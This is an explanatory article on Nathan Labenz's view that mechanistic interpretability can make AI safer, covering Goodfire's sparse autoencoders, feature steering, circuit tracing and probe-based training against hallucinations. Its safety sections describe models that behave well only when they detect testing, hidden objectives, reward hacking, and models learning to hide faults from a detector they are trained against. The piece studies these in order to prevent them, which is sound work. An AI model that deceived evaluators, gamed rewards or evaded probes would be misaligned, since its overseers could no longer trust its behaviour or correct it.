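# Nathan Labenz's Views on Mechanistic Interpretability as a Route to AI Safety

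## Who Nathan Labenz is and what the bet on interpretability means

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain a neural network's behavior by the computations inside it, instead of only comparing its inputs and outputs. Many researchers work on it for the sake of safety. They hope that someone who can see why an AI system acts as it does can also tell whether to trust it. Nathan Labenz, a technology entrepreneur who hosts the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, shares that hope. He interviews interpretability researchers, though he is not one himself. He restates their results until they agree that he has them right, then says what he thinks the results mean for the risks of AI.

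Labenz's page at The Cognitive Revolution gives his title as "AI Scout and Podcast Host". In The Cognitive Revolution's *The Case for Cautious AI Optimism, from the Consistently Candid podcast*, a mid-2024 interview with Sarah Hastings Woodhouse, he explained that he scouts because somebody ought to step back and take stock of the whole AI landscape. He also called the project "fundamentally flawed", because he had once aimed to have no major blind spots about AI, and AI had since spread into too much of society for anyone to manage that. He mostly avoids giving policy advice because he thinks people are still too confused about what AI is today to decide well what to do about it.

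Labenz came to AI through a business problem. Waymark, the company he founded, offered small businesses a do-it-yourself tool for making videos, but many customers didn't know how to start. Once language models could write a usable script, he decided that Waymark had to rebuild its product around them. In The Cognitive Revolution's *OpenAI's GPT-4 Discussion with Red Teamer Nathan Labenz and Erik Torenberg*, recorded in 2023, he says he dropped his other duties as chief executive, cancelled board meetings and offered the directors an introductory AI course instead. He later handed the job to a long-time colleague.

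In late August 2022 OpenAI gave Waymark, a paying customer, an early look at the model that became GPT-4. Labenz tested it full-time for two months and joined OpenAI's red team, the group that looked for the model's faults and dangers before release. In some tests he re-enacted consultations he had had with professionals, such as a dentist or an immigration lawyer, and found that the model's advice was usually about as good as theirs. The same version would also readily explain how to kill as many people as possible. The testing convinced him that alignment, the work of making an AI system act as people intend, "does not happen by default".

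### Why a trained network is opaque

Llama 3 8B, a language model that Meta released in 2024, is one long calculation with about eight billion adjustable numbers in it, its weights. The calculation turns a stretch of text into a prediction of the next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. At the start of training the weights are random and the predictions worthless. The training program measures how bad they are (the loss), uses a procedure called backpropagation to work out how the loss would change if each weight were slightly larger, and then moves every weight a small step the helpful way:

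new weight = old weight − step size × slope of the loss for that weight

This process is called gradient descent. After an enormous number of these steps, the model writes fluent text, but no engineer chose any of its eight billion values or knows what most of them do. Researchers can inspect every weight and every intermediate result, as Eric Ho, chief executive of the interpretability company Goodfire, stresses in the company's *On Optimism for Interpretability* (2025), but they lack a way to interpret them.

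The intermediate results are the activations, the numbers the network computes as it processes an input. They change with every text, unlike the weights, which stay fixed once training ends. Researchers search the activations for features, which are patterns that correspond to concepts. Occasionally a feature is easy to find. Labenz likes to recall a network that OpenAI trained around 2017 to predict the next character of Amazon reviews, in which a single number turned out to track whether the review was favorable. If every concept had its own number, interpretability would mostly consist of labeling those numbers.

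Labenz explained why it cannot be that simple in an August 2024 episode of The Cognitive Revolution with two of Goodfire's founders, Dan Balsam and Tom McGrath. He asked how many numbers a Llama model passes from one layer to the next, and McGrath said that Llama 3 8B passes 4,096 for each token. The largest model in the family, with about fifty times as many weights, passes 16,384. Labenz concluded that every fact, association and grammatical relation that later layers will need at that point in the text has to fit into those few thousand numbers, even though there are far more than 4,096 concepts in the world.

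Although 4,096 numbers can take on more combinations of values than anyone could ever use, they have limited room for concepts that later layers can pick out separately. McGrath described the numbers as one arrow in a space of 4,096 dimensions, and each feature as a direction in that space. Only 4,096 directions can be at exact right angles to one another, but vastly more can be almost at right angles. A network that uses these nearly perpendicular directions can hold more features than it has numbers, which is called superposition.

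The packing has a price, which a short calculation makes visible. Write the activations x as a sum of directions d₁, d₂, d₃ and so on, each of length one and each multiplied by the strength a of its feature:

x = a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + a₃d₃ + …

To read the first feature, multiply x by d₁ (the dot product):

x·d₁ = a₁ + a₂(d₂·d₁) + a₃(d₃·d₁) + …

The first term is the signal and the rest is interference. For random directions in n dimensions, each overlap is typically about 1/√n, which is 1/64 when n is 4,096. If twenty other features are active at equal strength, the interference is about √20/64, or 7 percent of the signal. If 4,096 others are active, it is as large as the signal. Superposition therefore works only when few features are active at once. Labenz gave a reason to expect this, which is that a given text may be about sports, science, or history, but is seldom about all of them. He wondered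 whether some of the stranger behavior of language models comes from prompts that activate rarely combined concepts together, causing them to interfere. McGrath said that this was possible but that nobody knew.

Networks are hard to read because any one number can take part in many features. Sparse autoencoders, the tool at the center of the 2024 conversation, try to separate those features. How tangled networks really are has since come into dispute, partly through Goodfire's own work. McGrath had used the example of a neuron, a single unit inside a layer, that responds both to the wheels of cars and to cats' ears. In October 2026 his colleague Nick Cammarata argued that a neuron of this kind in an old image-recognition model simply responds to a V shape that cars and cats share. Chris Potts of Stanford replied that the argument was little more than a hunch, according to *Goodfire researcher's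 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026). Another Goodfire post, as summarized in testingthewaters's *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (2026), reports that switching off the weakest 92 percent of neuron activations in language models raises the loss by only 2.9 percent. Both results are about neurons inside the layers and don't widen the narrow passage between layers that Labenz was describing.

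### From behavior to causes

The safety argument for interpretability starts from the fact that training selects for behavior. Gradient descent reduces a loss computed from the network's outputs, so two networks that give the same answers on all the training text get the same loss, whatever goes on inside them. Later stages of training, in which people rate a model's answers, also select for behavior, because raters don't see the computation behind the answers.

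A model can behave well for bad reasons. If it refuses to help with a crime, it may be taking the harm to the victim into account, or the request may merely resemble ones that raters marked down, or the model may have detected signs that it is being tested. While conditions resemble those of training, nobody can distinguish these causes by observing the model's behavior. They may lead to very different actions in unfamiliar situations, where a powerful system could do the most damage.

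Labenz encountered the difficulty in his own experiment, which he described to Hastings Woodhouse. He asked Claude 3, Anthropic's AI model, for a script to knock out a server, saying that Myanmar's military junta was using it to persecute people. Claude refused, and kept refusing through a long argument, even after conceding that it could not fully defend its position. Labenz was impressed, and called Claude 3 more ethical than the average person. But he distinguished understanding human values, which he thought such models plainly did, from caring about them, which he thought nobody could yet establish. More conversation would not settle the question, since it would only produce more behavior. He then brought up interpretability and told her he was "super bullish" on it.

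If researchers could identify the causes of a model's behavior, they could audit the model before release. Ho's example is the April 2025 update that made ChatGPT flatter its users excessively. OpenAI's expert testers had noticed that something felt off, and with better tools they might have traced the problem to a change inside the model. During use, an operator could monitor the activations for warning signs that don't appear in the text. When something went wrong, engineers could correct the mechanism responsible, whereas today they usually retrain the model on different data and hope that this fixes the problem. Elhage and colleagues had made a similar case in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, which testingthewaters quotes. They also hoped, more ambitiously, that the method might help anticipate safety problems in models that nobody has built yet.

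These uses require different depths of understanding. A monitor that catches half of all dangerous actions is worth having. An audit meant to show that a model has no hidden bad motive needs nearly complete coverage, because a motive could sit in the part that nobody has examined. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center wrote in response to Cammarata that researchers currently understand less than 0.01 percent of the inner workings of the best models.

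In August 2024 Labenz told Balsam and McGrath that a full accounting of why very powerful AIs do what they do was in some ways "the grand challenge for AI", and that "some would say that's the whole ballgame". He did not quite endorse that second view, but his position in early 2026 was close to it. Introducing The Cognitive Revolution's *Success without Dignity?*, an interview he gave that February, he wrote that the risks of AI will stay serious as long as people lack a solid understanding of how AIs work internally.

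### Money, talent and trust

Calling interpretability a bet means that people are committing resources to a science that may not be ready when they need it. Ho uses the word himself and concedes that success "is not guaranteed". He also borrows the idea of a race between interpretability and model intelligence from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. In mid-2024, Labenz expected to learn a good deal within a year or two about which concepts are active inside a model at any given time.

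Goodfire shows how quickly the money has grown. Ho had founded the recruiting startup RippleMatch, and Balsam was an early engineer there. The two left within a week of each other to work on AI and then met McGrath, who had worked at DeepMind from 2019 to 2023 and joined its safety team. Balsam became chief technology officer and McGrath chief scientist. McGrath wanted to start a company because it seemed the best way to find out what interpretability is good for. Balsam gave the more practical reasons that the research needs a lot of computing power and that paying customers would keep the researchers honest. The company is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit business with a stated public purpose, and Balsam said its long-term aim was a world in which people don't release models they don't understand.

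Goodfire raised a $7 million seed round in 2024. Anthropic joined a $50 million round the following year, and Amodei called mechanistic interpretability "among the best bets" for making neural networks understandable and steerable in Goodfire's *Announcing Our $50M Series A to Advance AI Interpretability Research*. Goodfire raised another $150 million at a $1.25 billion valuation in February 2026, which it announced in *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI*. By November 2026, OpenAI had explored buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, according to The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’*.

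Skilled people are scarcer than money in interpretability. Ho guessed in 2025 that fewer than 150 researchers worldwide worked on it full-time, and some of the best-placed among them have changed their approach. Smith, Nanda and colleagues (2025) reported in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that Google DeepMind's team had moved away from ambitious reverse-engineering toward problems whose solution would help directly.

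Trust is the stake that affects everyone else. If a developer releases a powerful model because it wrongly judged the model's internals to be sound, people who had no part in the bet will bear the consequences. Some of this trust already rests on Goodfire. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named it as one of four outside organizations that will work inside OpenAI to evaluate its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring.

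### Labenz's own stake

Labenz also has a financial stake in interpretability. He opened the August 2024 conversation by disclosing that he had put a very small sum into Goodfire's seed round and was therefore "an interested party". In a talk that IT Revolution published, he says he does occasional angel investing. His Goodfire stake might now be worth far more than he put in, since early shares in a company that reaches a billion-dollar valuation can multiply many times over. His show has also helped the company. In the introduction to The Cognitive Revolution's *Don't Fight Backprop*, the March 2026 episode with the same two founders, he mentions that a couple of Goodfire's customers discovered it through their first appearance.

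Advertising is a second tie. Anthropic's Claude was among the sponsors of that episode and of the show's release of his February interview. The February release also carried an advertisement for Google's NotebookLM. Anthropic is an investor in Goodfire and publishes much of the interpretability research that Labenz admires.

None of this shows that he has slanted a judgment for money. He told Hastings Woodhouse in mid-2024 that he had been bullish on interpretability "for a while", so his opinion seems to have led to the investment rather than the reverse, although he was probably already talking with Goodfire's founders by then. The money is more likely to affect which companies he invites back and how hard he presses them. His praise of a Goodfire result therefore adds little to the evidence from the experiment itself.

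His doubts call for some care too. When an investor in Goodfire says that nobody understands how AI systems work, he may be right, but he is also describing the demand for what Goodfire sells. A doubt about whether Goodfire's methods work deserves more weight, because it would go against his financial interest.

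## Sparse autoencoders and feature steering: the 2024 and 2025 conversations

When Labenz invested in Goodfire in the summer of 2024, most of the excitement in interpretability was about sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a second neural network that researchers train on the activations of the model they are studying, to separate the features that superposition packs together. It is very wide, and training pushes most of its units to zero. In the August 2024 episode of The Cognitive Revolution, McGrath called it "a fancy MLP" (an MLP is about the plainest kind of neural network) and said it worked far better than anyone had reason to expect.

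### From activations to labeled features

Goodfire's engineers run text through a language model, save the numbers that one layer passes on, and reuse them for many training runs, because running the language model is the expensive part. The autoencoder takes each saved list of numbers, x, and computes a strength f for every one of its features, of which there may be millions. Any strength that comes out negative becomes zero. It then rebuilds the list by adding up the features' directions, each multiplied by its strength:

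x̂ = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₘdₘ

Gradient descent adjusts the autoencoder's weights and directions to make this loss as small as possible:

loss = |x − x̂|² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₘ)

The squared error |x − x̂|² is large when the reconstructed activations differ from the real ones. The sum of the feature strengths, multiplied by a constant λ, penalizes activity, so training pushes the autoencoder to reconstruct each x from only a few of its many features. Labenz described the result as a row of perhaps millions of positions, each of which "only lights up every so often", so that someone can look at what activates it.

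To label a feature, researchers collect passages on which it is active and ask a language model what the passages have in common, since no team could read examples for millions of features. Balsam traced this automated labeling to a paper Cammarata co-wrote about individual neurons.

For example, suppose a network represents three features with only two numbers, using directions 120 degrees apart: d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (−0.5, 0.866) and d₃ = (−0.5, −0.866). Reading a feature means taking the dot product as before and setting negative results to zero.

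| Activation | Feature one | Feature two | Feature three |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0): feature one alone, at strength 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| (0.5, 0.866): features one and two, each at strength 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| (0.5, −2.598): the first activation plus 3 × d₃ | 0.5 | 0 | 2 |

When feature one is active alone, its reading is exact. When features one and two are active together, each reading is half the true strength because their directions partly cancel. A trained autoencoder can correct some of this interference by learning reading directions that differ from d₁, d₂ and d₃, but no choice of directions in a plane corrects it for every pair.

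The last row of the table is an example of feature steering, which changes the activations while the model runs:

new x = x + αd

Here d is the direction of the chosen feature and α sets how hard to push. Adding 3 × d₃ makes feature three the strongest of the three, but as a side effect it cuts feature one from 2 to 0.5. With 4,096 dimensions, feature directions overlap much less, but a hard enough push will still disturb other features.

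### Golden Gate Claude

In May 2024 Anthropic let the public talk to a version of Claude with its Golden Gate Bridge feature held at an artificially high level. The model brought nearly every conversation around to the bridge. Labenz worked out with McGrath how such a demonstration could run with little extra computation. Once the autoencoder has supplied the bridge's direction, engineers can add the same list of numbers on every run and leave the autoencoder out. McGrath agreed, though he didn't know how Anthropic had actually done it. By his count the autoencoder had about 34 million features, and users got the effect of one. Letting each user adjust a different set of features was a much harder engineering problem, which Goodfire hoped to solve.

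In his mid-2024 interview with Hastings Woodhouse on The Cognitive Revolution, Labenz saw a safety method in the joke. He suggested that if something strange was going on inside a model, people might detect it and turn it down, and that they might also turn up desirable traits.

By February 2026 he was also using Golden Gate Claude to argue about how capable AI will become. In an interview cross-posted on The Cognitive Revolution, his hosts raised an objection associated with the AI researcher Yann LeCun, that a system trained to predict the next word fragment, or token, learns correlations between words but never forms a model of the world. Labenz replied that developers now also train models on whether they reach the right answer, and that interpretability had more or less settled the matter. He granted that researchers who label features might be fooling themselves, but said "the proof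 is in the pudding", because when they turned up the supposed bridge concept, the model talked about the bridge. He also cited an older finding about embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words, in which adding the difference between "king" and "man" to "woman" gives "queen". He said this sort of order "quite demolishes the idea that it's all just noise".

He is right about the noise, because adding the bridge direction would not have changed the subject to the bridge if that direction played no causal part in the model. But a world model also needs relations between concepts, from which the system can work out what follows from what. A network could have a direction for the bridge without representing that the bridge crosses water. The king and queen example does concern relations, but it may not trouble a skeptic much. In March 2026 McGrath mentioned a new paper that traced this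 kind of tidy geometry to how often words occur together and to symmetries in language, which is roughly what the skeptic already thought.

McGrath's example from 2024, the chess program AlphaZero, seems stronger. AlphaZero never saw a human game, but McGrath argued that some ideas, such as the pin (an attack on a piece that can't move without exposing a more valuable one), belong to chess itself, so any network that plays well will come to represent them. In 2026, Labenz claimed only that AIs "definitely have some world model", not that they have a perfect one.

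Labenz extended the argument to scientific models. If a network forecasts the weather better than any human theory, he said in August 2024, it has probably learned concepts that people lack, so there is little reason to expect AI in general to level off at the standard of human experts. McGrath wasn't sure, because a single network trained on ten unrelated tasks might in effect be ten separate models that share little, and skill at predicting weather would then not improve its reasoning in language. Labenz thought the domains would blend, as poetry and chemistry already do in language models, though he admitted he had no very principled reason for saying so.

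Features thus support both his expectation of very capable AI and his hope of controlling it, but they support the expectation better. A few convincing cases are enough to show that models contain real concepts, but engineers who want to control a dangerous model need to find all the features that matter for the danger and know that they haven't missed any. Finding a Golden Gate Bridge feature among 34 million is very little evidence that they can do this.

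### The missing few percent

Labenz asked in August 2024 why developers don't build sparse, readable networks from the start. McGrath answered that the autoencoder is enormous. For Llama 3 8B, an autoencoder on a single middle layer might have three billion weights, or even twelve billion, which is more than the model itself has. Covering every layer and its main components would take 96 autoencoders.

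His other reason was that the model gets worse when an autoencoder's reconstruction replaces its real activations. Researchers compare this damage with the damage from deleting the activations altogether, and McGrath said that the reconstruction recovered "mid nineties percent" of the loss. If the intact model has a loss of 2 and deletion raises it to 10, for example, an autoencoder that recovers 95 percent brings it back to 2.4. Developers spend heavily on improvements smaller than that, and McGrath said the shortfall could be the difference between a $10 million model and a far cheaper one. Balsam compared a language model to a compressed file that the autoencoder unzips imperfectly, and pointed out that the compression is part of what makes the model useful.

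The missing few percent also matters for safety, but the loss doesn't measure how much. The loss is an average over ordinary text, so the reconstruction could omit a mechanism that operates only in rare situations with little effect on the loss.

Balsam briefly mentioned another problem. When Goodfire trained several autoencoders for one experiment, tiny differences in how they started sometimes led to "pretty different results." If the autoencoders were simply finding features already in the model, separate runs ought to agree more closely.

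Labenz then asked McGrath for the skeptic's case. One argument McGrath gave was that some concepts may be uninterpretable. He thought this position had been retreating for years, like a god of the gaps, though he expected that some features would be very hard to understand and might never be worth the effort. Another was that interpretability may work, but some other method, such as fine-tuning (further training on chosen examples), may always work better. McGrath answered that fine-tuning is brittle, and compared it to breeding wheat by trial and error before genetic engineering. He also conceded that he wasn't going to believe the skeptics too much: "Otherwise, I'd be doing something else."

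Labenz pressed McGrath on what an uninterpretable feature would look like. McGrath described one whose removal wrecks the model's output but whose examples make no sense however long anyone studies them. He didn't know whether anyone had ever found one, and in his experience people who gave up had usually looked only briefly. These are reasonable answers to the claim that interpretability is impossible, but they address less well the objection that it is possible but too expensive, because McGrath left the question of cost for further scaling to settle.

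### Circuit tracing and the two gaps

By the next conversation, The Cognitive Revolution's *Mechanistic Interpretability* in May 2025, Anthropic had published two papers on circuit tracing. Its researchers replaced parts of Claude's computation with sparse features, then traced how earlier features influenced later ones on the way to an answer. Where the features failed to reproduce the model's own numbers, the researchers added an error term to make up the difference on that prompt. The trace therefore ends in the right answer, but it includes error terms that nobody has explained.

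Labenz had read the papers closely and praised Anthropic's interactive displays, but he was struck that there was "a lot that is not being reconstructed". He asked the Goodfire founders, who had not written the papers, how close the field was to a reconstructed model that simply works. He was still uneasy more than a year later. In The Cognitive Revolution's *AI:AM Highlights* (2026), he and his co-host Prakash Narayanan read a newer Anthropic paper on air. Labenz recalled all the residuals and correction terms in the tracing work and said that a neat diagram makes them easy to forget. His doubt carries some weight because it concerns research he admires, from a company that sponsors his show.

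In 2025, McGrath answered by distinguishing the gap between the model and its approximation, which the error terms measure, from the gap between a feature and its label. If someone turns up a feature and the model behaves unexpectedly, the feature may be a poor approximation of what the model computes, or it may be a good approximation that is mislabeled.

Researchers had been narrowing the gap between model and approximation by ordinary machine-learning work. Part of the gap comes from the loss function's penalty on feature activity. In the toy case, with x = (2, 0), an autoencoder that gives feature one the strength a has a loss of (2 − a)² + λa. This is smallest at a = 2 − λ/2, so the autoencoder always underestimates the feature's strength. Some newer designs avoid this, for example by fixing how many features may be active instead of penalizing their strength. Others train the autoencoder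 on how well the language model performs with it inserted.

The same penalty on active features also distorts which features appear. McGrath gave the example of a feature for words that start with the letter A. The autoencoder may also learn a separate feature for "aardvark", and since the penalty is lower for one active feature than for two, the general feature then doesn't activate on aardvarks. Researchers call this feature absorption. As far as McGrath knew, nobody predicted it; people noticed it while checking something else. This is a problem for monitoring, because a feature that seems to track deception could fail to activate on the very kind of deception that has its own feature. A design called Matryoshka reduces the problem by arranging features in nested groups, where a small group has to account for as much as it can before larger groups account for the rest.

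Labeling was further behind. McGrath called the standard method "a little primitive", since the language model that writes the labels is given only text on which the feature fired. To label a feature, he would also steer it and trace what it affects. Labenz suggested giving the labeler much more text, because a feature for continuing a pattern might be invisible in a 20-token snippet but obvious in 20,000 tokens. Balsam agreed that this could help where people already know what to look for. But he said that a labeler can only offer the kinds of explanation found in its training data, and many features in a model of the genome match no known biology. They might be discoveries or steps in the model's own calculation. Labenz, who had hoped that researchers could find new science by looking inside such models, said that Balsam was complicating his "naive optimism".

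Features can help people before either gap closes. In March 2025 Anthropic described an experiment in which its researchers trained a model to have a hidden bad objective and asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. Three teams succeeded, according to *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They used sparse autoencoders, attacks on the model's behavior, and searches of its training data, so it's unclear how much the autoencoders contributed.

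More recent work at Anthropic addresses the labels directly. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) grants that sparse autoencoders have taught researchers a great deal, but says that such tools "don't speak for themselves". In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) replace the list of features with a written explanation. As Labenz explained it on air, the system describes an activation in a sentence or two and then rebuilds the activation from that description. A bad description therefore makes the reconstruction less accurate, whereas a sparse autoencoder's labels are added afterwards and don't affect the reconstruction. Accurate reconstruction still doesn't prove that the words mean what they appear to mean, because a text's phrasing can carry information that a human reader would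 miss.

### Money, compute and dark matter

Labenz asked in May 2025 whether the field lacked computing power or ideas. McGrath said he would love to put a million dollars into one interpretability training run and feel he had got a million dollars' worth of information, but for the moment "we couldn't productively do a single million-dollar training run." The admission is more believable because it was awkward for McGrath, the chief scientist of Goodfire, which had just raised $50 million. Balsam made the point more softly, saying that existing tools were already useful to customers but that fully reverse-engineering a model would take new techniques.

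One reason for McGrath's caution was a study by Josh Engels and collaborators of what they called the dark matter of sparse autoencoders. They asked what would happen if researchers kept making autoencoders bigger. Roughly, the unexplained share of the activations might follow a curve like this, where m is the number of features and c, k and p are constants:

unexplained share = c + k/mᵖ

If c is zero, enough features will eventually explain as much as anyone likes. Otherwise, progress levels off at c whatever the budget, which is how McGrath described the results.

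Labenz objected that the scaling laws for language models contain a constant too, and nobody considers them failures. McGrath replied that a language model can't predict text perfectly because the same opening can continue in different ways. He was much less willing to accept a floor on the error of an interpretability tool, and with reason, since the activations it has to reproduce are already in the computer's memory. He didn't know what the dark matter was. It could be memorized material, structure that sparse autoencoders are badly suited to capture, or noise that doesn't affect what the model writes. The study can't rule out noise because it measured how much of the activations went unexplained, not how much the gap hurt the model's predictions. McGrath knew of no one who had repeated it with newer designs, but he expected dark matter would still turn up.

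Labenz adopted the term "dark matter" when discussing the paper that he and Narayanan read in July 2026. The paper introduced a different tool, the J-lens, which looks for directions in the activations that make a given word more likely to appear later. By his reading, when the researchers changed those directions, the model's behavior changed as predicted 50 to 70 percent of the time. He called that incomparably better than chance and attributed the rest to "dark matter or dark cognition".

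### The shape of a week

More features would not necessarily mean more understanding, even if reconstruction were perfect. Balsam pointed out that a wide enough autoencoder could give every example it had seen its own feature, which would let it reproduce them all without explaining anything.

The days of the week show what a list of features leaves out. Researchers have found that language models can represent them as points around a ring. In idealized form, day number k sits at

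(cos(360° × k/7), sin(360° × k/7))

and moving on one day means turning by a seventh of a circle. To find the day three days after Friday, the network can turn by three sevenths, and the same rule works from any starting day. A sparse autoencoder represents the ring as seven separate features. In the March 2026 conversation on The Cognitive Revolution, Labenz imagined finding Monday at position 1 of the autoencoder, Tuesday at position 5,027 and Wednesday somewhere near the end. Each label would be right. But someone working from the list alone would need 49 separate facts, one for each pair of a day and a shift, to describe what the ring does with a single rule.

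McGrath thought the seven features were a legitimate but incomplete description. He pictured numbers as lying on a helix, with each feature covering one small patch of it. A feature for "about five" responds strongly to five and more weakly to four and six, but the list of features doesn't show that the patches join up.

This may also explain some of what the circuit-tracing papers found. When Claude adds two numbers, the traces look like a jumble of overlapping rules of thumb. Balsam had warned in 2025 that the measuring tool might be producing the jumble. He pointed out that other researchers have found small networks that do a related kind of addition with smooth trigonometric functions, which a tool that reports only separate features could never show. McGrath added in 2026 that each trace covers a single sum. Traces of 17 plus 54 and 13 plus 99 show how the model handled those two sums,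 but an explanation of how it adds would have to hold for any pair of numbers.

Labenz asked why people care so much whether features are simple directions. McGrath cited scientific curiosity and control. An engineer who adjusts the Monday feature changes only one point on the ring. To make the new behavior hold for every day of the week, the engineer has to find the ring and change it as a unit.

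## Using interpretability to shape training: the March 2026 conversation

An engineer who found the ring of weekdays inside a network would still need a way to change it. In 2026 Goodfire proposed making such changes during training, an approach it calls intentional design. *Intentionally designing the future of AI*, a Goodfire essay McGrath published in February, describes the aim as using interpretability to shape what a model learns from each piece of training data. McGrath compares today's cycle of training, testing and retraining to open-loop control, in which a controller acts without feedback. He wants a closed loop, like an autopilot that corrects a plane's course after a gust of wind. This requires seeing where training is heading and being able to redirect it.

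In the March episode of The Cognitive Revolution, McGrath said he expected a language model, rather than people, to look at every data point. It would work from a document that sets out how the finished model should behave.

### What a training step would teach

Labenz restated the observation half of the plan using the essay's example, a text in which someone does arithmetic while talking like a pirate. Training on the text makes a model better at arithmetic and more likely to talk like a pirate, because both help it predict the next word, though an engineer may want only the arithmetic.

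At each token, backpropagation gives a list of numbers, g, for how the activations would have to shift to lower the loss. A sparse autoencoder gives the features active at that token, each with a direction d and a strength f. The method compares the two:

score of a feature = average over the text of f × (d·g)

A positive score means that training on this text would push the feature up. Suppose the arithmetic feature has strength 2 and d·g is 0.3, while the pirate feature has strength 1.5 and d·g is 0.8. Their scores are 0.6 and 1.2, so training on the text would teach the model pirate speech more strongly than arithmetic. Labenz suggested that a language model could read a labeled list of these scores and decide which changes to allow.

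In Goodfire's real example, the list also included "encouraging and positive language" and transitional phrases beginning with "So", which nobody had set out to teach. But the list can leave out a lesson for the same reasons that a sparse autoencoder can miss a concept. A feature that is inactive on the text has zero strength and therefore scores zero, and a concept the autoencoder never learned has no score. McGrath himself calls the method "somewhat hacky".

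Labenz also saw that the method needs concepts that have already formed, and asked how early in training it could start. Balsam guessed that it could start at some point during pre-training, the long first stage on general text. McGrath wanted to begin with post-training, the later stage in which developers shape a model's behavior, because attempting both meant tackling two extremely hard problems at once.

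### Not fighting backpropagation

The obvious way to drop the pirate lesson is to delete its part of g:

new g = g − (g·d)d

Here d is the pirate direction, and the subtraction removes the component of g along it. McGrath said this works very poorly. He called it fighting backpropagation and said "gradient descent will always win." Backpropagation runs from the output back toward the input, so a deletion halfway through the network changes only what the earlier layers learn. The later layers still receive the full signal and can learn to produce pirate speech. Pirate words still lower the loss on this text even if the direction is deleted in more places.

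His alternative is to change what lowers the loss. He gave the example of inoculation prompting, which other researchers had tried on reward hacking, where a model exploits flaws in a task to score well without doing what the designers intended. If a developer forbids this and the model does it anyway, the reward teaches the model to ignore instructions. With inoculation prompting, the developer tells the model during training that exploiting the flaws is fine, and drops the permission afterward. Labenz took this to mean that the reward no longer conflicts with the instructions, so the model keeps learning to follow them, and Balsam agreed.

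The pirate text illustrates why the unwanted lesson shrinks. When a language model trains on a word it already gives probability p, training pushes the word's score up in proportion to 1 − p. If the model gives "matey" a probability of 0.02 in an arithmetic answer, the push is 0.98. Adding an instruction to talk like a pirate to the prompt might raise the probability to 0.9, which would reduce the push to 0.1. The push toward the right sum stays about the same, because the instruction doesn't help with arithmetic. When the engineer removes the instruction after training, the model should have learned the arithmetic but little of the pirate talk.

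McGrath pointed out that inoculation prompting is still open-loop. The developer writes one instruction in advance and applies it to all the data, so it does nothing about lessons nobody anticipated. Goodfire hopes to choose the intervention after seeing what each example would teach the model.

### The hallucination experiment

Goodfire's first demonstration was simpler. In *Features as Rewards* (2026), Prasad, Watts and colleagues tried to make a model state fewer falsehoods, or hallucinations. They used Gemma-3-12B-IT, an open Google model with about 12 billion weights, and LongFact++, a set of about 20,000 prompts that call for long factual answers on subjects such as medicine, law and history. They held back 999 of the prompts for testing, according to Goodfire's blog post on the work, also titled *Features as Rewards*.

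Gemma answered the prompts, and a stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, picked out the checkable claims and used web search to label each one as supported or not. The researchers then trained probes, small classifiers that detect one property from a model's activations. One probe locates the claims in Gemma's answers, and another estimates the probability that each claim is false. When that probability is high, the system asks Gemma in a separate exchange to keep, retract or correct the claim. Two more probes, also trained on Gemini's judgments, score the retractions and corrections.

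Those last two scores supplied the reward for reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many responses and training makes the well-rewarded ones more likely. To earn a high reward, a response also had to be readable and on topic, as judged by the original Gemma. The probes ran on a copy of Gemma that training never changed. After 360 training steps, the researchers tested the new model with the probes still in use. For each claim the probes flagged, the model wrote 32 possible responses, and the probes helped choose one to add to the answer before the model continued.

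This complete system produced 58 percent fewer hallucinations than the original model. Prasad and colleagues divide the reduction as follows.

| Source of the reduction | Share of the original hallucinations |
|---|---|
| The trained model makes fewer false claims on its own | 10 percent |
| Corrections placed in the answer lead to fewer false claims later in it | 35 percent |
| Retractions and corrections repair false claims, minus any new errors | 13 percent |

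Only the 10 percent reduction would remain if someone used the trained model without the probes. The largest part of the total reduction comes from putting corrections into the text, which stops the model from building on an error and may also make it more careful. Much of this effect needs no reinforcement learning, since Goodfire reports that the untrained Gemma got a 24.9 percent reduction in the same way. When the researchers kept the trained model's corrections out of the answer in progress, the total reduction was 31 percent, about what the untrained model achieved with the probes and corrections in place.

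Labenz noticed that the corrections accounted for much of the effect. He described the reinforcement learning as punishing the model for getting into a hallucinating state at all, and McGrath called the summary excellent. In the paper, however, the training rewards the model for how well it repairs a claim after a probe has flagged it. The 10 percent is therefore a side effect of practicing repairs, which makes it more interesting but harder to explain.

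The experiment worked because the activations contained information that Gemma wasn't using. When the researchers chose among 256 corrections using Gemma's own grades from 1 to 10, the results were nearly 15 percentage points worse than when they used the probes. McGrath suggested that a model learns to represent made-up statements because its training text is full of them, and that it needs the ability to make things up for fiction. Post-training may never have taught it clearly enough when not to use that ability.

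Probes are also cheap. The team spent about $3,818 computing rewards for the first 300 steps, and estimated that Gemini with web search would have cost about $344,064. But in the final test the probes caught only 56 percent of the trained model's hallucinations, and the model mishandled 42 percent of those.

### Labenz's doubts and the founders' replies

Researchers have found that training a model against a detector can hide a fault instead of removing it. Labenz's friend Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, calls this kind of training "the most forbidden technique". Labenz thought Goodfire had an "interesting and clever way" around the problem, but wasn't sure how far to trust it.

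McGrath pointed to the use of a frozen copy. The model in training receives only a score for what it writes, and he thought this made it easier for the model to change its behavior than to defeat the probe. Gemini could also check, independently of the probes, whether the claims had become more accurate. Balsam said that researchers at FAR AI, a safety organization, had found setups in which hiding does happen, and that the conditions deserve study.

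The outside check is the best part of this reply, but Gemini isn't fully independent. It also labeled the data used to train the probes. If it consistently mistook some kind of false claim for a true one, the probes would learn the mistake and the test would miss it. The researchers audited samples by hand to guard against this. Nobody has a reference to check against for a fault such as deception, because you can't find out why a model said something by searching the web.

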